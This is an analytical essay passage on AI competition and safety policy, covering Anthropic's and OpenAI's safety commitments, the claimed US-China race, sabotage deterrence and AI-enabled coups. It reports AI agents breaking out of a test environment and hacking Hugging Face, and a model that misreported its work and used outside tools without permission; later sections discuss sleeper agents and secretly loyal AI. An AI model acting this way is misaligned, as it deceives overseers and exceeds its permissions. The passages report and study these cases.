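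Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, it changed the rule because of what it expected rivals to do rather than in response to a particular rival's actions.

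Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not call the risk low, but the results were not enough to prove it was high. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would face that problem too, but it could wait for a solution without falling behind.

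In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. The admission is some evidence that competition mattered, because it is awkward for a company that recruits staff on its reputation for care. It is not decisive, because competition is also a more respectable excuse than the cost of a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the change but is not wrong. He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the change a broken commitment. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic issued in July 2026, still has the appendix on competitors.

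An earlier case shows that timing alone is poor evidence that competition led a developer to relax a safety rule. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its third safety level, it also narrowed that level's security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. A critic might suspect that Anthropic was hurrying to launch a model, but the date doesn't show that a competitor influenced the decision. Anthropic gave a technical explanation that did not mention competitors. It said the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one.

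### Shorter tests and outside grades

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of a new model, o3, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revised framework, which makes more use of automated tests, appeared shortly after these reports.

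OpenAI defended its shorter tests as more efficient. They may be, since a program can try more dangerous requests in a day than a person can in a month. OpenAI may also have automated its tests because rivals left it less time. To tell whether safety suffered, someone would have to compare the problems the short tests missed with those longer tests would have caught, and only OpenAI has the records to do that.

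The Future of Life Institute's index grades AI companies on their safety practices, which is a broader measure than testing time. In December 2025, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its standards may be severe, but it applied the same standards to every company. The differences in grades suggest that competition does not push all developers down to the same level, although the index cannot show how careful any of them would be without rivals.

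### The delays of 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents created by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to Reuters (Seetharaman, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

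According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which took about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. It wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

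OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) explains. The release came 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses had access at first, and that OpenAI was presenting the model as better than Anthropic's best.

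On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) both reported the confirmation. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety.

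These delays show that rivals don't always force a company to release whatever it has, though rivals could still make it less careful. In Gan's model, even a racing lab accepts a delay that makes catastrophe much less likely. The race removes smaller precautions, and the public rarely hears when a company decides not to take one.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI less than it appears. An agent that misreports its work and acts without permission is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. It had other models to sell as well. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had been releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

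Politics may have played a part in the August slowdown. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced it just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that did not slow down. But the Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests also came shortly before the announcement. Timing alone does not prove that the threat influenced OpenAI, just as it does not prove that a rival caused a developer to take a shortcut.

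According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that the pause was a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI was arguing for common rules at the time, so it had an interest in stressing that disadvantage. Still, a company that says restraint puts it at a disadvantage and practises some anyway has given better evidence of its priorities than a policy document could.

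### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also raise safety standards. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and lets the market push other companies to adopt it. The term does not refer to building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

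Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect at times with customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Other companies can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

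Amodei accepts that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Anthropic's customers and staff might agree, but they see only the practices that spread, not how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

Safety policies are the clearest case of a practice that spread. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own in September 2023. But governments were also asking for them. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might therefore have written theirs even without losing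 any recruits to Anthropic. They might also have copied a useful template or wanted a document to show critics.

Hiring records could help distinguish these explanations. If Amodei is right, the records should show companies changing a practice after losing candidates who mentioned it, and companies that hire from a different pool changing less. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies. He also asks recruits to pass on the message, so rivals may hear about a practice more often than they would if recruits raised it only on their own initiative.

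Copying a safety measure is better evidence of a real rise in standards if the measure is burdensome. A company interested only in its image would copy easy, visible measures, such as publishing a policy, and leave out burdensome ones. Anthropic reports that some companies have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own. Such filters use computing power and can block legitimate work, so they are better evidence than a policy is. OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-6 Astra only to businesses at first also limited its sales, and Semafor thought it echoed Anthropic's earlier restricted release of a model called Mythos. But both models had strong hacking abilities, so OpenAI may have reached the same solution independently.

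It also matters whether a standard survives when the company that introduced it backs down. If recruits and customers reward caution, a rival could have won some over in February 2026 by making the unconditional promise to pause that Anthropic had just dropped. OpenAI, however, had adopted its exception for careless rivals ten months earlier. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI in loosening its commitments, just as OpenAI may have followed Anthropic in strengthening its own in 2023. The only evidence for either explanation is the order of events and Anthropic's general remark about competition.

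A newer case could provide a better test. In autumn 2026, in his proposals for pacing the frontier, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The order of events fits a race to the top, but the White House Accord had also called for such steps across the industry, and OpenAI had its own reasons to seek outside help after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's internal discussions would show whether it was already planning the assessments before Anthropic's commitment, and whether staff or job candidates had asked for them. Outsiders can more easily watch whether OpenAI lets the evaluators publish embarrassing findings and keeps inviting them back afterwards.

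## The claimed race between the United States and China

American officials and AI companies often say that the United States is racing China and that the harm from coming second would go far beyond lost sales. A country has good reason to hurry if a short lead in AI can become lasting dominance over its rivals. The best Chinese models have usually been a few months to a year behind the best American ones, so the argument for hurrying depends on what a country could do with a lead of that length.

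### The case that a short lead could last

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence. Whoever controlled it would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, enough to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks this military advantage would defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, because better sensors could find the rival's submarines and tiny drones could disable its missiles before launch. He also thinks a dictator who controlled superintelligence could hold power permanently, since robot soldiers and police would never join a revolt.

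Aschenbrenner's historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

At Aschenbrenner's rate of a century of progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth roughly 20 to 30 years of military technology, as in the Gulf War, while a lead of seven months would be worth about six years. He adds that a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, but the Gulf War does not support that stronger claim. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone did not explain the coalition's victory, which also depended on serious Iraqi mistakes.

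Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner thinks a long lead would make AI safer, because the leader could pause for safety work without falling behind. A six-month delay would be possible with a lead of two years but not with a lead of two months.

The White House made the race official policy in July 2025 with a plan titled "Winning the Race". Its opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, describe a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. *What Trump's AI Action Plan Means* (Carvao, 2025) quotes President Trump's preamble, which says AI and similar technologies can reshape "the global balance of power". The plan also compares AI to the space race, but reaching the Moon first did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union.

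Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears above all that an authoritarian government will get ahead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that AI can help build better AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, expands on this. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and some of the people they rely on may refuse. Anthropic warns that AI could remove this limit, and that China's government already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

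All three arguments assume that an early lead can grow or last. Aschenbrenner expects the lead to last because the leader could disarm everyone else, and the White House because the leader would set the standards. Anthropic argues that a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, which let it get more from the next round of computing.

### DeepSeek and the value of a secret

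DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024, but kept o1's training method and most of its written reasoning secret. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and explained how it had trained the model, mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check.

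The release wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, as Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Many investors had seen reports that DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on training. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1. It left out research, failed attempts, salaries and the cost of owning the chips. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that it cost about as much as one would expect given how fast training was getting cheaper.

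OpenAI therefore gained about four months from its secrecy about o1. DeepSeek had caught up with the model OpenAI was selling, but not with o3, the stronger model OpenAI had already announced in December 2024.

### Measuring the gap

Estimates of China's distance from the front vary from almost nothing to most of a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) gives the American lead in March 2026 as 2.7%. The index's 2025 edition calculated such percentages from ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% also comes from Arena, it is easy to misread. Arena's leading models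 had ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough for the top American model to win roughly 56% of votes against the top Chinese one. The percentage also depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to match each level reached by American models. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model to lead the index has been American, whereas the Stanford report describes the two countries as trading the lead since early 2025.

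The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, choosing its tests before seeing the results. Some of the tests use problems that developers cannot find online and train on. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. By the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

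| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly unpublished) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 keeps up on the public tests and falls well behind on the others. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

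The same pattern appeared in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi beat the best American models in Arena's test of building web pages. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the leading American models succeeded about 20 times. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what ordinary users could do with them.

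The lag in months is more informative for the race argument than the percentages, because Aschenbrenner and Anthropic worry about science, weapons and hacking, which are more like the hard tests than a vote on chat answers. But even seven or eight months may be an underestimate, because developers have stronger models they haven't released. And when AI improves faster, the same lag can mean a larger gap in ability.

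### How China keeps up

Ideas spread through published papers, staff who change jobs, and models that anyone can download. Chinese developers can also use distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives the developer much of the benefit of the original research without repeating it.

American companies forbid competitors to distill their models, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the ban. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's weak hacking results, which is plausible because a model can't learn from answers that the stronger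 model refuses to give. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into Kimi's hacking ability.

A distilled model learns from an existing model, so distillation is better for staying close to the leader than for getting ahead. It also fails if the leader stops selling its best models.

The other limit on Chinese developers is chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by using smuggled chips and renting American ones in other countries' data centres.

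Aschenbrenner expected chips to matter less. He thought China could make good enough chips itself, and that the main constraint on both countries would be electricity supply, which China expands quickly. So far, chips have constrained China more than electricity has. His prediction that China would keep up by taking American ideas has been more accurate, although he expected spies to steal them.

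An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed people who expect this rule and better defences against distillation to slow Chinese companies down. Zhipu AI planned to release its next major model in November, but the launch may slip into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

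If each Moonshot model is seven months behind the frontier at release and the company releases one every six months, its lag rises from 7 to 13 months before the next release brings it down again. With a new model every year, the lag rises to 19 months. China's lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between. Gul describes China as having dozens of strong developers that take turns leading, and the United States as having three.

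### What China says and spends

The United States and China can be in a race to AGI only if both are trying to build it. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its main recent policy, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, is about using AI. The initiative aims for more than 70% of the population or economy to use AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets no date for AGI.

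Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Others have more modest aims. DW describes Chinese companies as responding to the chip limits with dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology.

Investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the difference. The Chinese figure leaves out most state money, and it must also leave out companies' own budgets, because Alibaba alone planned in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, or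 nearly $18 billion a year. The American figure also leaves out large companies' own budgets, which are far bigger than Alibaba's.

There is good evidence that companies in the United States and China are trying to build AGI, but much weaker evidence that China's government is racing to build it first.

### Whether there is a finish line

Many critics object that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line. Models improve gradually, and a country that is second this year can still benefit from AI and lead next year. Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory", and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest. Yet it also hopes to "lock in" a lead, so it still treats a lasting advantage as something a country can win.

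The best reply is that AI-driven research could make a small lead grow, so the point where such research begins would work like a finish line. If AI triples the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, and China reaches that level seven months after the United States, then the United States will make as much progress in those seven months as it used to make in 21, and the gap in ability will triple.

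However, if research in China also triples in speed, the gap in time will stay at seven months. The gap will grow only if Chinese research speeds up less, perhaps for lack of chips. If it doubles in speed, for example, China will reach in month 25 what the United States reached in month 12, a lag of 13 months. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on both AI-driven research and a lasting advantage in computing power.

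Public models do not yet show such growth. CAISI's estimate of eight months in April 2026 is close to Epoch AI's average since 2023, although AI was already helping with research by then. The effect may still be small, or developers may be keeping the results to themselves.

### Several contests instead of one

Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the US Department of Defense, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued in *The Real AI Race* (2025) that the United States and China are in several contests at once. They are competing to build the best model, to put AI to use in their economies and armed forces, and to supply it to the rest of the world. A country can lead in one contest and trail in another, so the question of who is winning has no single answer.

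Anthropic's similar list ranks having the most capable models first because they help a country in every other contest. That reasoning is partly right. Anthropic points out that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open models than the best closed ones. But a weaker model can win customers if it is cheap. V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model in five of CAISI's seven price comparisons. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI judged DeepSeek's models worse than American ones but still found that they were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese AI.

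In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power comes mainly from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through the whole economy, and less from inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought new machinery into many industries. Spreading a technology this way takes decades, so a lead of a few months in invention would hardly matter.

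Ding's theory does not predict that China will win. In other work, he found that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. The AI Plus initiative looks like an attempt to correct this weakness.

One objection to Ding is that AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, whereas a company can start using a new model in an afternoon, and a sufficiently capable model might reorganise the work itself. Some uses of AI also don't require wide adoption. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which selected partners received in April 2026, can find and combine software flaws by itself. In one month, the makers of Firefox used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs as their monthly average in 2025. A spy agency could do great damage with a few months' exclusive use of such a model, so Ding's argument is stronger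 for economic power than for hacking.

### A useful word for lobbyists

Businesses also cite the race when asking for things they want anyway. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies lost the right to use copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was facing several copyright lawsuits at the time. Anthropic asks the government to act against distillation, which would protect the country's lead and Anthropic's sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, argued that the United States should keep selling chips to China so that the world's developers continue to build on American technology.

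Both supporters and opponents of a ban on chip sales to China cite the race, which suggests that calling it a race does little to settle the policy question. But claims about the race can still be true when they serve the interests of those making them. Anthropic gave up revenue in 2025 when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, and CAISI, which has no products to sell, also finds China several months behind. It is sensible to check the factual claims of interested parties, and the least well-supported of these is that a lead would last.

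### Beliefs that start races

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous whether or not one exists. If American leaders announce that they intend to dominate, Chinese leaders have reason to fear them and speed up, which would create the race the Americans had described. Such talk also makes it harder to discuss safety with the other side, or to listen to people at home who advise caution.

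In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing for superintelligence. Even Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is consistent with this. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so he was predicting a future race. The national mobilisation he proposed would have been one of the surest ways to alert the party to AGI.

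He would reply that it will wake up anyway, because no government could fail to notice AI starting to automate skilled work and companies spending trillions of dollars. This is reasonable, and restraint in the United States would not stop DeepSeek from pursuing AGI. But governments can notice a technology without concluding that the winner takes everything, and they are more likely to conclude that if the leading country keeps saying so.

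The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb is a well-known case of mistaken belief about a rival. In 1939, scientists who had fled the Nazis urged the United States to study atomic weapons, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier. In 1942, however, German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept only a small research programme. The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the German threat. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost everyone else carried on.

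The second case is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s, so the mistaken fear of a gap helped produce an arms race.

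Governments can also underestimate a rival. On 20 September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three weeks earlier, having built it with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

AI is easier to observe than missiles in one respect, because anyone can test a Chinese model on the day it is released. But unreleased models and governments' intentions are as hard to see as German plans were in 1942. In both historical cases, better information corrected the mistake about the rival but did not stop the programme that the mistake had helped to start. If the same is true of AI, it is very important to check whether there is a race before building institutions to win it.

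### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments believe that the first superintelligence would dominate the world, they may not let a rival finish building it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, based a proposal on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation will deter every state from trying.

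Sabotage could begin with spying and with insiders who quietly spoil a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to attack and hard to protect. To make it more stable, they want governments to say in advance what they would respond to, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which China would inevitably notice and have reason to attack.

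The main criticism, which Jason Ross Arnold made in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states may not detect a bid for dominance in time. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. They also cannot reveal a better algorithm, which might let a developer reach the same result with far fewer chips.

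To deter the leader, the threatened attack also has to be likely enough to stop the project. If a rival has a 70% chance of noticing in time and a 60% chance of succeeding when it attacks, it stops the project only 42% of the time. A state that expects to rule the world if its project succeeds may accept that risk. Even a successful attack may only delay the leader. If it sets back a state with a seven-month lead by three months, that state is still four months ahead and is now hostile to the attacker.

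Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have answered that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines, and that AI companies are poorly defended against spies. Both points are fair, since nuclear powers have lived with vague thresholds for decades, and a state with agents inside a company might learn of a breakthrough within days.

Uncertainty is even more dangerous when the threat is to strike first. During the missile gap, American leaders who overestimated the Soviet force built more missiles, which took years and gave them time to discover their mistake. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government that overestimated its rival's progress would have to attack within weeks or months.

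## AI-enabled coups

Even if a country wins an AI race against another country, its president, a general or the head of an AI company might use the technology to seize the state. Machines could do work that earlier plotters could get only from human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this could happen, even in an established democracy. The report is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. It considers future systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

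### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought argues that this need for cooperation spreads power through society, and that AI could remove the need by replacing these people. Anthropic makes a similar argument about China's government, but Forethought applies it to any institution whose leader might want more power.

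Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 3% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is only 5%. If 100 copies of one AI model with the same 3% chance of refusing take their place, the copies will probably all decide the same way, so the plot has a 97% chance of going undisturbed. People influence each other, so a human plot would have a better than 5% chance, but its leader would still have to worry about every recruit.

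Forethought estimates that if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, one company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion AI workers. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion people. The assumption about efficiency is generous, but even if each AI worker needed a thousand times as much computing power, the company would still have the equivalent of 5 to 50 million people.

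Between 1950 and 2010, military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups. Very few took place in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. Democracies are more vulnerable to executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020. He thinks AI makes executive coups more likely and might bring back military coups.

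### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Some AI systems may be openly loyal to the head of an institution. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. If a robot replaces the operator and still only follows instructions, nobody checks whether they are legal. A head of state could give respectable reasons for demanding such obedience, since many formally command the armed forces, and the threat of war would make the demand hard to resist. Davidson told AXRP that an army of obedient robots would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but that he was not confident the text forbids it.

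Other systems may have a secret loyalty, appearing to work for one institution while serving someone else. Senior people at an AI company are best placed to build such a system, because they control how the company trains its models. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, although Forethought describes the deception in today's models as basic and easy to discover. The danger grows if AI takes over AI development, because fewer employees will see what goes into each new model.

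Finally, a few people may have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's. It could help them outmanoeuvre political opponents, influence public opinion, break into computer systems or develop weapons.

| Risk factor | Who could best exploit it | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Heads of state and military commanders; executives within their own companies | Legislators, judges and voters can see it and object |
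| AI with a secret loyalty | Leaders of AI companies; also officials, senior employees or foreign spies | Staff or auditors may discover it, even years later |
| Exclusive access to powerful AI | AI executives, who have it by default; officials, if the government takes over development | Rivals with similar AI, and employees who can use the same models |

Each factor makes the others worse. For example, an executive whose AI researchers obey nobody else would not need a human accomplice to build a secret loyalty into an AI system.

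Davidson sees more technical obstacles to a coup by a company than to one by a head of state. A company would have to hide what it was doing from its own staff, the armed forces' security checks and tests that don't exist yet. A head of state could openly demand loyal AI systems and defeat opponents as they appeared. He is especially worried about countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power. He ranks coups as the second most important risk from AI, after a takeover by AI itself.

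It is uncertain how much an exclusive AI adviser would help. In a University of Zurich experiment that surprised Davidson, AI-written comments on Reddit were among the most persuasive, but changing a stranger's opinion online is much easier than winning over a parliament. He expects AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at programming or mathematics. A computer can check a program immediately, whereas a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then it is hard to tell why it did.

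### How a lead turns into exclusive access

Rising training costs and automated AI research could both reduce the number of developers competing at the frontier. Forethought adds that the leading developer could extend its lead by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons.

Companies also use their models internally for months before they release them. If AI speeds up research, the same delay will leave customers further behind, just as a fixed lag between two countries can become a larger gap in ability. A company could then have far better AI than the public without changing its release policy.

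Access may narrow inside the company too. Today many employees can use the newest models because they need them for work. As the models become more dangerous, security staff will have reasons to restrict access, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. If AI replaces most of the researchers, few employees will still need access. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

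### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic provided the first real test of these predictions in April 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This let them repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

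Forethought had predicted that companies would keep advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons, and Anthropic did. But Forethought had also recommended sharing such abilities first with the people who secure critical systems, which is almost exactly what Anthropic did. A conspiracy among some 200 organisations, several of them Anthropic's direct competitors, would also be very hard to sustain. The arrangement is still worrying because one company decided who deserved protection. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion, but it had set up the project itself and could set its own conditions for joining.

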